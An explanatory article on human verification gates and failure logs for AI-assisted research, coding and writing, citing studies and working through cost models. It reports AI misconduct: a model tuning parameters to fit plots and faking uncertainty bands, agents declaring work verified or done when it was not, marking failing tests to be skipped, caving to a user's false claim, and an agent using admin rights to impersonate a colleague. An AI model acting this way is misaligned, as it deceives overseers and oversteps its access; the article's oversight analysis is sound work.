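# Human Verification Gates and Failure Logs in AI-Assisted Research and Creative Work

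## What goes wrong in long AI-assisted work, and the two remedies

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now draft papers, run analyses, write code and help with novels, in projects that can last for weeks. They make errors, and two remedies are common. A verification gate is a point in a workflow where work stops until a named person has checked it against a stated criterion and decided whether it can continue, which keeps errors from going further. A failure log is a running record of each error's type, its cause, how someone caught it and what changed as a result, which should make the same error rarer or at least easier to spot.

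In *Vibe physics*, an essay on the website of the AI company Anthropic, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes a project that could have used both remedies. He wanted to see whether Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 could carry a real calculation through to a finished paper, on the shape of the particle spray that electron–positron collisions produce. The leading models had all failed when he asked for the whole paper in one prompt, so he coached one instead. He allowed himself only text prompts and did not edit files or paste in his own calculations. Over two weeks the model produced 110 drafts. When he examined the work, he found that the model had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the mistake that caused the mismatch. Most of the errors were small, and the model could fix them. A couple of days later, he asked it to double-check, and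 it found nothing more. It also made a plot with uncertainty bands that looked great. The work behind the plot was, by his account, basically faked, and the model had written draft after draft on that basis before he noticed.

The project did produce a paper, which Schwartz considers rigorous and thinks would normally have taken a year. That was surely due in part to a specialist who kept looking after the model had stopped finding anything.

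Schwartz was acting as the reviewer, the person who checks work at a gate. A model that does this job is an AI reviewer. An error that passes a gate unnoticed is an escaped error, and this happens even at respected gates. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, assigns three or more reviewers to every submission. Fortune (2026) reports that GPTZero, a Canadian startup, still found AI-invented citations in at least 53 papers that the conference had accepted in 2025.

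*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls a task long-horizon when success depends on carrying information forward from one interaction to the next, keeping dependent pieces consistent, or repairing earlier mistakes. A long session is work of this kind, regardless of how many steps it has or whether it takes an afternoon or a month. What happens at step 40 depends on what was done at step 4.

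Both remedies predate AI-assisted work. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM described formal software inspections, which were in effect verification gates. A small team read through a design or a piece of code, and the work had to meet written exit criteria before it moved on. In the same year NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential incident reports from pilots and air traffic controllers so that others can learn from them. A failure log is a small, private version of this system. The idea of fixing the criterion before seeing the result comes from pre-registration of studies. Since 2005 leading medical journals have required investigators to register a clinical trial before they enrol patients.

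### The errors that matter

Invented sources are the easiest problem to count. The Decoder reports that a team led by Maxim Topaz checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. The team counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of four large databases. The rate stayed at about four per 10,000 papers through 2023, but was 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The test cannot show who or what made a reference up, so the link to language models rests on the timing, though it is hard to think of a better explanation. The test would also miss an invented reference with a real title. Other invented references closely resemble real work. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in *Nature* by Naddaf and Quill, describes how the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned that a dental journal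 had cited him for a paper he did not recognise, with a title resembling that of a preprint he had posted in 2021.

A model can also misreport the result of its work in its written summary. In one run that Wang and colleagues examined, an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or file editor) had to verify a list of gyms. It noted that the distances it was using were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Someone who read only the summary would have had no reason to doubt it.

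An AI can also contradict material that the project has already settled, such as by having a character who died in chapter three of a novel make a phone call in chapter twenty. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It (2026)* tests what agents do when a user wrongly claims that correct work needs changing. In one trial, the user pasted in a false claim that a company's approved dollar-to-euro rate had moved from 0.92 to 0.88. According to the company's records, the approved rate was 0.92 and only the external treasury feed could show a later change. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a sub-agent change the file, then told the user that the rate card now reflected the live treasury figure. xAI's Grok 4.5 also accepted the false claim, but its run ended before the file changed.

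Agents also stop following instructions. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) gathered 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a model to pick out 6,623 accounts of agents that mishandled delegated work. Of these, 13.0% involved ignored instructions and another 11.5% involved departures from the expected course of work, such as an agreed plan. One user complained that after they approved a plan, the agent quietly did something else. Failures to follow instructions and plans fell from about 31% to 21% of the complaints over the eighteen months, which may mean that newer models follow instructions better.

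The last kind of failure is partial work presented as complete. It is probably the most awkward to handle at a gate, because the report the reviewer receives is itself faulty. Agents claimed to have done something they had not in 10.3% of the accounts, and stopped early in 4.5%. One user discovered that an agent had reported a job as done without updating one of fifteen files. The new function was there, but nothing called it. Another user asked for failing software tests to pass, and the agent marked them to be skipped.

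These percentages describe what people complain about, which is a poor guide to how often things go wrong. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, showing each one short scenarios of particular failures. The ranking of failures on Reddit had almost no correlation with the share of users who said they had met each one. Unaided memory was also a poor guide. When asked at the outset to describe a failure of their own, only 36 of the 73 gave a specific one, although every kind on the list was familiar to at least some of them once they saw a scenario. That is a fairly strong argument for writing errors down when they happen. The users also rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice.

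### How an error spreads, and when it becomes debt

An error does limited harm if later work doesn't build on it. Wang and colleagues' running example is an agent in a simulated software company that had to get the location of some code from a colleague called Alex Turner, copy the code and start a server. The agent used its administrator rights on the company chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and, for the remaining 81 turns, reported that it was waiting for a reply. Each of those turns would have made sense if Alex had received the question, but the agent never checked that he had.

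People pass errors on in the same way. Ben Williamson of the University of Edinburgh found citations to an article under his name that he had never written, which the university's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026) calls a "phantom article". He traced it through Google Scholar and found that a growing number of papers treat it as a real source, according to Digital Humanities Now's summary, *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026). A language model probably produced the reference, though nobody has proved it, and the later authors may not have used AI at all. Each new citation makes the article look more established, so the next author has less reason to look it up.

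Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, call what builds up in such cases verification debt, meaning the validation work that someone must complete before anyone can rely on a claim, method or result. A claim that carries this debt may be true, but the grounds for relying on it are incomplete. The debt builds up because models produce work faster than people can check it. A model can produce a derivation or a literature review in moments, while checking it may mean reading the original papers, repeating an analysis or asking another expert. Even a two-line answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate.

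In their account, debt starts when somebody carries an unchecked idea into a later claim or decision, for instance by designing an experiment around it. A speculative idea can go unchecked for months without creating debt, provided everyone can see it is provisional. Once other work depends on the idea, each further step makes a mistake more damaging and the original basis harder to reconstruct. Celik and Al-Hashimi give the example of a researcher's claim that rests on an assumption supplied by an AI system. Someone has checked both. The AI system then proposes a second claim, and the researcher schedules a test of it but has not yet run the test, so the gate after the second claim stays shut. Using that claim anyway would carry debt past the gate, and if the test later failed, everything that depends on the claim would have to go back for review.

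This seems right, and it means that not everything has to be checked. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, at different stages of verification, while mathematicians were still checking its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem from the month before. Celik and Al-Hashimi cite this as a case of work being produced faster than it can be checked, but under their rule a manuscript becomes debt only when another argument relies on it. They accept that checking everything would halt research, and they let work through a gate with debt outstanding if an accountable person has explicitly accepted it. Their article is a commentary and reports no data. They call the scheme a set of testable propositions, and nobody has yet shown that teams who track their debt make fewer errors.

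Catching up on unchecked work also requires records to check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research, most of them built on language models. About 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces that a reviewer would need to reproduce a run.

### Fifty steps at 99%

Small error rates add up quickly. Suppose that a project has fifty steps, that each comes out right 99 times in 100, and that no step influences another. The chance that all fifty are right is 0.99 multiplied by itself fifty times:

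0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

So about 60% of such projects contain no error. With a hundred steps, that share drops to 37%. For a fifty-step project to have a 95% chance of containing no error, each step would have to be right about 99.9% of the time, which means cutting the error rate tenfold.

In real projects, steps influence one another. If the 99% is the chance that a step comes out right when every earlier step was right, the 60% still holds without assuming independence, because every step in an error-free project follows only correct steps. Dependence changes what happens in the other 40% of projects. If steps were independent, a project would contain half an error on average, and most flawed projects would have a single mistake. When later steps take a mistake as input, their reliability may fall far below 99%, and one early mistake can cause a dozen wrong items.

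*The Delegation Danger Band (2026)* shows how strong this inheritance can be, at least in small models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. When notes from an earlier stage of a task held only the basic evidence and an outdated conclusion, every model tended to follow that conclusion, and accuracy fell by between 33 and 78 percentage points. When a current, corroborated note appeared beside the old one, the stronger models resisted the outdated conclusion. Current frontier models are much larger and may resist better. The remedy that helped the stronger models was a written correction placed where the next step would read it.

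Dependence can also come from a shared cause. A misread brief causes errors in many steps, and some projects are harder than others. Errors then cluster in certain projects, so more projects finish without errors than the multiplication predicts.

### What experiments have measured

The calculation also assumes that the fiftieth step is as reliable as the first. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of how conversation length affects performance. They split 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving school arithmetic into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In a problem about stockpiling snowballs, for example, the fact that two melt every fifteen minutes appeared only in a later message. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, fifteen models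 scored 39% lower on average than when they got the same instructions whole.

When the models received all the pieces in one message, as a list, they kept 95.1% of their original score, so the loss did not come from splitting up the instruction. Laban and colleagues also ran every conversation ten times, which let them separate a model's best work from its consistency. Best-case scores fell by 16% on average, while the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. The models tended to guess at missing details, offer a full answer too early, and then build on that answer even after new information had contradicted it. They also gave too little weight to the middle turns of a conversation. Restating everything at the end partly helped. On four of the tasks, it raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 93.0 when the model received the whole instruction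 at once. All fifteen models are now well behind the frontier, so these numbers are out of date, but it is still worth checking whether a model is treating an early guess as fact.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) ran a newer experiment on documents that go through many edits. Their paper, *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, introduces DELEGATE-52, a benchmark built from real files in 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, Python code, recipes and fiction. Each edit is paired with one that reverses it. For example, the model splits a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original. Software written for each field compares the result with the original, so changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but reordering the ingredient list does not. Ten such round trips make twenty interactions.

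After twenty interactions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9% for fidelity to the original, Claude 4.6 Opus 73.1% and GPT 5.4 71.5%, an average loss of about a quarter. Across all 19 models, the average loss was half. Scores were lower for files of 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) than for short files, and GPT 5.4 fell below 60% after a hundred interactions. Giving GPT 5.4 tools for editing files and running code slightly lowered its score after twenty interactions, to 68.3%. The main exception was Python, which 17 of the 19 models handled without loss.

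The errors were in the document, and the next edit started from the damaged version. A long, cluttered conversation cannot explain the decline, because each edit ran in a fresh session.

About 80% of the damage came from round trips that lost ten points or more at once, with near-perfect work in between. A few clean edits are therefore weak evidence that the rest are clean. Weaker models tended to drop content, while most of the loss in frontier models was content that was still there but wrong, which is presumably harder for a reviewer to spot.

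These large failures allow a rough check on whether failures are independent from one round trip to the next. The table shows how many of each model's runs would contain at least one large failure after ten round trips if every trip independently carried the failure rate observed on the first.

| Model | Failed on the first round trip | After ten, if independent | After ten, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
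| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 49% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 13.7% | 77% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 13.9% | 78% | 55.2% |

All three did better than the multiplication predicts, most likely because a model fails almost at once on some files and hardly ever on others.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test, with little human checking between steps and a simplified set of tools. It says that production systems can reduce the losses with verification loops and software built for the field. Models have also improved quickly. GPT-4o, which is sixteen months older than GPT 5.4, scored 14.7%. The 25% loss is therefore best read as a figure for unsupervised editing by the models of early 2026, and later models probably lose less.

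Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on research-style questions, back to the earliest fault that led to each failure. In the runs where they could measure position, the median fault entered 18% of the way through. Most faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information (42%) or fabrications (26%). The fault then remained in the run for about two-thirds of its length before it surfaced. In 37 of 88 runs, it came earlier than the step human annotators had previously marked as decisive, usually because the plan or fact sheet already contained the wrong assumption.

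In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on that evidence in only seven of those. A deviation was flagged in 29 runs. No agent fully removed the faulty belief or plan in response, and agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. Returning the agent to the point just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the brief or a rule for stopping, so a restart would have repeated it.

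Two things weaken these findings. Claude, a model, annotated the runs from a written protocol, and no human has yet checked a sample of its annotations, though it located the fault within one step of the human label in 59% of the runs that had one. The study also covers only failed runs. If an agent noticed its mistake and recovered, the run would have succeeded and been excluded, so the study cannot show how often agents correct themselves. It does show that when agents fail, the evidence is usually already in the record, often early enough for a person who is still paying attention to use it.

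## How a verification gate is built and where it is placed

A verification gate has six parts: the submitted work, the evidence that comes with it, a criterion, a person who decides, a set of possible decisions and a record. Du, in *What rebuilding a systematic review taught me about using AI responsibly*, describes five such gates, which he calls checkpoints. He is a doctoral researcher in urology who uses AI to organise records and test code for systematic reviews, which gather and weigh all the research on a question. For one recent review, searches of three databases returned 9,643 records, and merging exact duplicates left 5,032 candidate groups. The team did not start screening, the stage at which researchers decide which studies to include, although the spreadsheet looked ready. They still had another database to search, the search strategy needed an independent review, and the final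 duplicate checks were unfinished.

### The parts of a gate

The submission should be one fixed version of the work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of research and practice on AI agents that write software, gives the example of an approver who sees the digest of the exact file awaiting release. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so any edit changes it. If the agent alters the work after approval, the approval doesn't cover the new version. This is easy to forget in a chat window, where a model asked to fix one paragraph may also reword others without flagging the changes.

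The evidence should give the reviewer a practical way to discover that the work is wrong. Jarmak contrasts this with an explanation, which only describes why the work might be right. Suppose an agent changes how a program retries a failed request. It can write a persuasive paragraph on why the new timing won't overload the server, but a test that simulates a failure and the passage of time is more useful because it shows whether the retries ever stop. For a citation, the equivalent evidence is the source passage, placed beside the sentence that relies on it. Du once found an old conference abstract in his files that gave precise study counts and pooled effects, but there was no extraction sheet, analysis code or references to support them. Although the figures may well have been correct, his team marked them as unverified and rebuilt the analysis.

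The criterion is the question the reviewer has to answer, and it should require more than a "yes." Anyone can tick a box saying they reviewed a change. Jarmak would ask which permission boundary the change affects, and which refused request shows that the boundary still holds. Before Du takes a number from a medical study, he writes a sentence saying which patients it concerns, what the comparison was, which outcome the study measured, when, and what kind of effect it is. If the sentences for two studies differ, he doesn't pool them, even if the software would accept both. For instance, improvement while patients are taking a drug is different from recovery that lasts after they stop.

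One named person should decide. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, tried out a template for documenting human oversight in four fields, including hiring. In the hiring case, two people formally held the oversight role, and filling in the template exposed the risk that neither would take responsibility. The named person must also be able to judge the work. Celik and Al-Hashimi propose keeping the gate shut on any claim outside the researcher's field until a suitable reviewer has examined it. That is sound advice for a university department, but a student or novelist working alone may have nobody to ask.

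The reviewer can pass the work, send it back for repair, reject it, or openly accept the risk and let the work through with a note of what remains unchecked. Similarly, when Du cannot tell whether two papers draw on the same patients, he records a possible overlap and does not count a second study. Silence should never count as a pass. Jarmak allows an emergency bypass when delay would be dangerous, provided that the record includes the person responsible, the reason, the scope of the exception, the evidence they had at the time and the follow-up that is due.

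The record should include all of this, including rejections and unanswered requests, as well as any changes the reviewer made. Jarmak describes a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting its date range or target. The approval rate is 100%, even though the agent would have made a material mistake every time without these corrections. Such corrections are among the most useful entries in a failure log.

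### What a gate has to cover

A finished draft rarely shows which of its statements the next step relies on. Celik and Al-Hashimi propose showing this in a map of the project with six kinds of entry: questions, claims, sources, assumptions, tests and outcomes. Arrows show which sources support or contradict a claim, which assumptions underpin it and which tests examine it. Each entry also shows whether it came from a person or an AI system and whether anyone has checked it. A paper attached to a claim counts as support only after someone has read it and found the evidence there.

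To work out what a gate must cover, the reviewer starts at the coming decision and traces back through everything it depends on. Suppose a project has forty claims, and the next experiment relies on one of them, the claim that a certain gene marks aggressive tumours. Two papers support this claim, assuming they studied different patients. The gate then covers the claim, the two papers and the assumption, and the other 39 claims can be checked later.

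A correction follows the same arrows in the other direction. In a real cancer project, Du's team found that a paper that seemed to independently validate a finding had reused an earlier public dataset. If that happened in the imagined project, the assumption would fail, and the two papers would no longer count as separate support. The claim would go back for review, along with the experiment's design and any later claim that cites the gene. Without a map, somebody has to remember everything that needs review. Du keeps a smaller version of the map, a ledger that links papers to patient groups and datasets and gives a source for every judgement that two of them are independent.

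The shape of the map affects how much work a correction causes. In a simple chain, there is only one path to follow, but when many claims share the same evidence, one revised assumption can reopen several at once. Celik and Al-Hashimi are most wary of a ring, in which claims support one another in a circle. Agreement between several AI agents can also be a ring if they rely on the same sources or on each other's output, and going round it again adds no evidence.

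Keeping such a map takes time. Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest that AI agents could draft the entries and flag whatever a revision affects, while experts validate the result. This gives the experts more AI output to check, and if the model leaves out an arrow, they may never learn that the dependency exists. Celik and Al-Hashimi also warn that a polished diagram can make a weak argument look authoritative and that a recorded check may have been superficial. Most projects could probably manage with a one-page list of the dozen or so claims the conclusion depends on, each with its sources, its assumptions and the name of whoever checked it.

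### Where to put a gate

A gate works best before anyone has seen results that could sway the decision. Du's team stopped before screening. If they had discovered the missing database after screening, they would have decided how hard to search while already knowing which studies looked promising. A reviewer who approves the rule for discarding outliers before seeing the effect cannot favour the rule that produces the nicer result. If Schwartz had approved the parameters in his physics project before there were any plots, the model would have had much less room to adjust them to fit, or at least the change would have been visible.

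Irreversible steps also need a gate in front of them. As Jarmak points out, a checkpoint after a release can only document what happened. The same is true of submitting a paper, deleting raw data or emailing a publisher. She keeps a permanent list of irreversible and far-reaching actions that require a person's approval, however well the agent has behaved. A good record on one kind of action is little evidence of reliability on another. An agent that has restarted a service cleanly hundreds of times may still be unable to safely replace the passwords that other programs depend on.

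While a verification request is pending, the agent has to pause only the steps that depend on the item under review. If those steps continue, a rejection may arrive after they have already used the item. Pausing all work would also prevent this, but one doubtful item could then hold up a lot of work that doesn't depend on it. The claim map helps identify which steps to pause.

The third place for a gate is at anything many later steps depend on, such as a research plan, a definition, a dataset or a novel's backstory. Most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced went wrong at this level, and early. Checking a one-page plan takes about ten minutes, probably less effort than any other check in the project.

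### Every step, milestones or a sample

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. The participants usually looked at the final result first. If it seemed wrong, they read through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. One said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

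Zhou and colleagues then built a model that picks the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time. A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose that a check takes c minutes, that each step has a probability e of going wrong, and that redoing a step takes w minutes. With a check every n steps, checking costs c/n minutes per step. An error means redoing the faulty step and everything after it up to the check, which is (n + 1)/2 steps on average, so the expected rework is about e·w·(n + 1)/2 minutes per step. The total is lowest when

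n ≈ √(2c / (e·w))

With five-minute checks, ten-minute steps and an error rate of 1%, n is ten. For a fifty-step project, the times in minutes are roughly as follows.

| Schedule | Checking | Expected rework | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 250 | 5 | 255 |
| After every ten steps | 25 | 27.5 | 52.5 |
| Only at the end | 5 | 127.5 | 132.5 |

If the error rate were 10%, the best interval would shrink to about three steps.

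This result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that a check takes five minutes whether it covers one step or ten. That is reasonable if the reviewer can test a compact result, such as a total that has to match the accounts, but wrong if the reviewer has to read all ten steps. The second is that a check catches every error. Zhou and colleagues' full model also treats every step before a passed check as correct, although people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of the 40 trials with their first eight participants.

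A study with 48 participants tested a schedule of intermediate checks, using simulated agents with errors taken from real failures, such as a shopping agent that did not replace an out-of-stock item. Compared with checking only at the end, intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Neither figure measures how many errors got past the checks.

A random sample suits large batches of similar items. If 20 of a paper's 400 references are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them, so it is a good way to detect a bad batch. But on average it contains only three of the wrong references, and the other 17 stay in the paper unless a bad sample triggers a full check. That rule should be set before anyone draws the sample, and the model should not influence which items are chosen. Sampling is a poor choice for a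 claim that the whole project rests on. It also works poorly for rare, large failures like those that caused most of the damage in the document-editing experiment by Laban, Schnabel and Neville.

People who try to check everything often do it badly in practice. In a workshop for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave specialists in psychology and computer science twenty minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, which left under fifteen seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, and found it ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing on borderline cases or on areas where they understood the AI to be weak. These are participants' impressions, so they do not establish which approach finds more errors.

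### When a gate pays

Whether a gate is worth having depends on the resources it uses and the losses it prevents. Let p be the probability that an item is wrong and L the loss from an undetected error. Without a gate, the expected loss per item is p·L.

With a gate, every item costs c to review. If the item is wrong, the reviewer catches it with probability h, the hit rate, and the repair costs r. Otherwise the error escapes and still costs L. If the item is correct, the reviewer may flag it by mistake, with probability f, and each false alarm costs k. The expected cost per item is now

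c + p·[h·r + (1 − h)·L] + (1 − p)·f·k

The gate pays when this is less than p·L, which simplifies to

p·h·(L − r) > c + (1 − p)·f·k

The left side is what the gate saves by catching errors early, and the right side is what is spent on reviews and false alarms.

For example, a claim might have a 5% chance of being wrong. Fixing an error takes 20 minutes if the reviewer catches it and 300 if it escapes. The review takes 5 minutes, and the reviewer catches 80% of wrong claims and flags 5% of correct ones, with each false alarm wasting 10 minutes. On average, the gate saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 280 = 11.2 minutes of rework per claim and takes 5 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 10, or about 5.5 minutes, for a net saving of about 5.7 minutes.

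If the reviewer catches only 35% of wrong claims, the saving drops to 4.9 minutes, which no longer covers the time spent on review. The break-even hit rate is about 39%, but the hit rate is the number a team is least likely to know. The team can estimate review time from a calendar and rework time from experience, but it doesn't see the errors a reviewer missed until they cause a problem. Unless someone plants known errors and counts how many the reviewer finds, the team can't tell a hit rate of 35% from one of 80%.

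The formula also explains the placement rules. If ten later steps depend on a claim, L includes the time needed to redo all ten. Before an irreversible step, L may be very large. With L at 3,000 minutes, even the reviewer who catches only 35% of errors saves about 52 minutes per claim, and the review takes 5.5. But if only 1% of claims are wrong and an escaped error takes 300 minutes to fix, even the reviewer who catches 80% saves just 2.2 minutes per claim.

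These averages include the reviewer's five minutes in the review cost, but not the two days the draft may wait for review. They also don't reflect that most people would reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid errors that could end a career or injure a patient.

### What the reviewer needs

The hit rate depends partly on whether the reviewer is in a position to catch errors. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), an effective overseer needs the ability to change the outcome (causal power), enough understanding of the situation (epistemic access), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. In a research or writing project, the reviewer therefore needs the power to stop work, access to the evidence, the competence to judge it, enough time, and some willingness to use these means.

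Power is the easiest of these to fake. Jarmak built a queue to hold decisions that her agents were not allowed to make. Her audit found that some scripts skipped the approval step if a required component was missing, so an action could go ahead without anyone's consent. Engineers call this failing open. She recommends testing the gate in a safe copy of the system by rejecting something, removing the components one at a time, and letting a request expire, to see whether the work stops by every route. A researcher can do a simpler version by rejecting a draft and checking whether the next session still builds on it.

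Power may also affect how reviewers see their role. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing drones, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than those who had one. A co-author who receives a finished paper an hour before the deadline has similarly little choice. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

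Gaube and colleagues divide access into three stages: the relevant information has to be available, the reviewer has to notice it, and the reviewer has to interpret it correctly. If the decisive line in a log is buried among thousands of others, the information is available, but the reviewer will probably miss it. Interpretation depends on competence, and no interface can make up for a reviewer who doesn't know what a plausible result looks like. Time affects all three stages. Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly, in which case a reviewer may officially have enough time but be worse off for using it.

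The best-known critique of human oversight suggests that these conditions are often missing. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), Green compared 41 government policies with research on how people work with automated systems. He concluded that people are generally unable to perform the functions that the policies assign to them. Requiring oversight can then make things worse by giving a false sense of security and making a faulty algorithm look acceptable. Green would require institutions to justify using an algorithm at all and to show that its overseers can do the job.

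It is unclear how far this applies to research and writing. Officials often judge predictions about people that may not be confirmed or refuted for years, if ever. Jarmak observes that a code reviewer can inspect the exact change, run tests, look at the history and delay the release. Checking a citation is similar because the source is available to read, but judging whether a scene works is closer to the official's problem.

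Even for code, the evidence for human gates is thin. Jarmak reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records and graded the support as only "directional", with no strong item behind it. She cites only Green's critique and the four-condition framework, which has not been empirically validated as a general test. The case for human gates in coding therefore rests mostly on reasoning, and a team that wants to know whether its own gate works will have to measure it.

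### Whether more gates are always safer

The argument for adding gates is that each independent reviewer catches errors the others missed. If one reviewer catches 80% of errors and a second, independent reviewer catches 80% of the rest, only 4% escape, and with enough reviewers almost none should.

A second gate is much less worthwhile than the first. In the example above, the first reviewer reduces the share of wrong claims from 5% to 1%. An identical second gate would save 2.2 minutes per claim but take about 5.5, so it would be worthwhile only if an escaped error wasted more than about 700 minutes. Only about one in seven of the claims the second reviewer flagged would be wrong. The reviewers are also unlikely to be independent, since both may trust the same faulty source, or each may assume that the other has checked carefully.

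Two gates are safer than one, though they take more work, unless they compete for the same person's attention. Suppose a reviewer has a fixed amount of time for each claim. One careful check catches 80% of errors, but if the reviewer splits the time between two hurried checks, each catches only 35%. Together they catch 1 − 0.65², or 58%, so the share of errors that escape rises from 20% to 42%. More requests also make approval fatigue more likely.

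The 35% is an assumption, but some evidence supports the general pattern. Jarmak cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues (2025) in which people reviewed only the cases that automated monitors had flagged. Compared with blanket review, this raised the hit rate by about 15%, at a false alarm rate of 1%. The experiment involved agents misbehaving covertly, so the size of the gain may not carry over to ordinary drafts and analyses.

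Extra gates can also introduce errors. The example assumed that a false alarm wastes ten minutes, but a reviewer who "corrects" something that was right may damage the work and everything that depends on it. If the average false alarm wastes more than about 130 minutes, the gate wastes more time than it saves, even with a hit rate of 80%. This is most likely when the reviewer knows less about the subject than the model does.

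Adding gates therefore does not always make the work safer. When reviewing time is limited, a few gates with a longer review at each usually make more sense than many short ones, starting with the plan, the claims that carry the conclusion and the last step before publication. Mechanical checks are a partial exception, since they need the reviewer's attention only when they fail.

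## What gates have caught and missed in research

Most teams don't know how many errors their gates miss, and few experiments have compared the same research with and without gates. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) report one such experiment in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*. Their system, HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), uses AI agents to turn a dataset into a draft economics paper. They carried out 280 runs, some with gates and some without, all on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

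### An experiment with three gates

HLER stops at three points for a person to choose the research question, approve the identification strategy (the argument for why the data can reveal a cause and not just a correlation), and decide whether the paper is fit to publish. The first two decisions come before anyone has seen the final estimates. HLER also uses fixed code to build the dataset and run the statistics. In the comparison system, which had no gates, the model wrote that code itself.

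The main experiment had 200 runs, 25 for each system on each of four datasets: UK Biobank, two large Chinese surveys of health and retirement, and population registers from Qing-dynasty Liaoning. Three experts graded every run on whether the data could answer the question, whether the causal argument was credible, and whether the text matched the results and cited real sources. A run failed if the research it put forward had at least one critical defect. Seventy-two of the 100 runs without gates failed, compared with 16 of the 100 HLER runs. The graders classified each failed run by its most serious defect.

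| Most serious defect | HLER | No gates |
|---|---|---|
| Question the data cannot answer | 4 | 17 |
| Error in data handling or code | 1 | 1 |
| Causal argument that does not hold | 5 | 15 |
| Invented references or facts | 3 | 21 |
| Text that does not match the results | 3 | 18 |
| All failed runs | 16 | 72 |

A gap this large is very unlikely to be chance, so something in HLER worked. It is much harder to tell how much the gates contributed.

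The scoring makes HLER's failure rate hard to interpret. The graders found no credible causal argument in 35% of HLER runs, yet only 16% count as failures, because a run counted as a success if the gatekeeper spotted a flaw and refused to approve the study. That is a sensible way to score a gate meant to stop bad work. But the comparison system had no way to refuse, and a gatekeeper who rejected everything would have had a 0% failure rate.

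If every flawed study counts, whether or not someone stopped it, the published figures put HLER's rate roughly between 35% and 74%, depending on how much the three kinds of flaw overlapped. In the comparison system the flaws overlapped almost completely, so HLER's true rate is probably near the lower end. That would still be about half of 72%, but a much smaller improvement than the headline result.

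Based on the same figures, at least 19 of the 35 runs with a weak causal argument must have ended in a refusal, so the gates together had a hit rate of at least 54%. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many runs the gatekeepers refused or how many of those were sound. Without a false alarm rate, readers cannot tell whether the gatekeepers were good at recognizing weak arguments or simply refused many runs. The graders were not supposed to know which system had produced a run, but only HLER could have produced a record that ended in a refusal.

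### Gates or fixed code?

The two systems differed in their code as well as their gates. To separate these effects, Zhu and colleagues ran another 80 studies on the Chinese surveys, 20 for each combination of code and gates. The last column below gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the gates had no effect, calculated here from their counts using Fisher's exact test.

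| | Failed with gates | Failed without gates | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.48 |
| Code written by the model | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 0.20 |
| Both combined | 13 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 0.11 |

With fixed code in place, adding gates lowered the failure rate from 35% to 20%. That is a difference of three runs, and chance alone would produce one at least as large almost half the time. The experiment would have needed about 140 runs per combination to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 35% to 20%. The evidence for fixed code is stronger, because fixed code cut failures from 23 of 40 runs to 11 of 40, with p at about 0.012.

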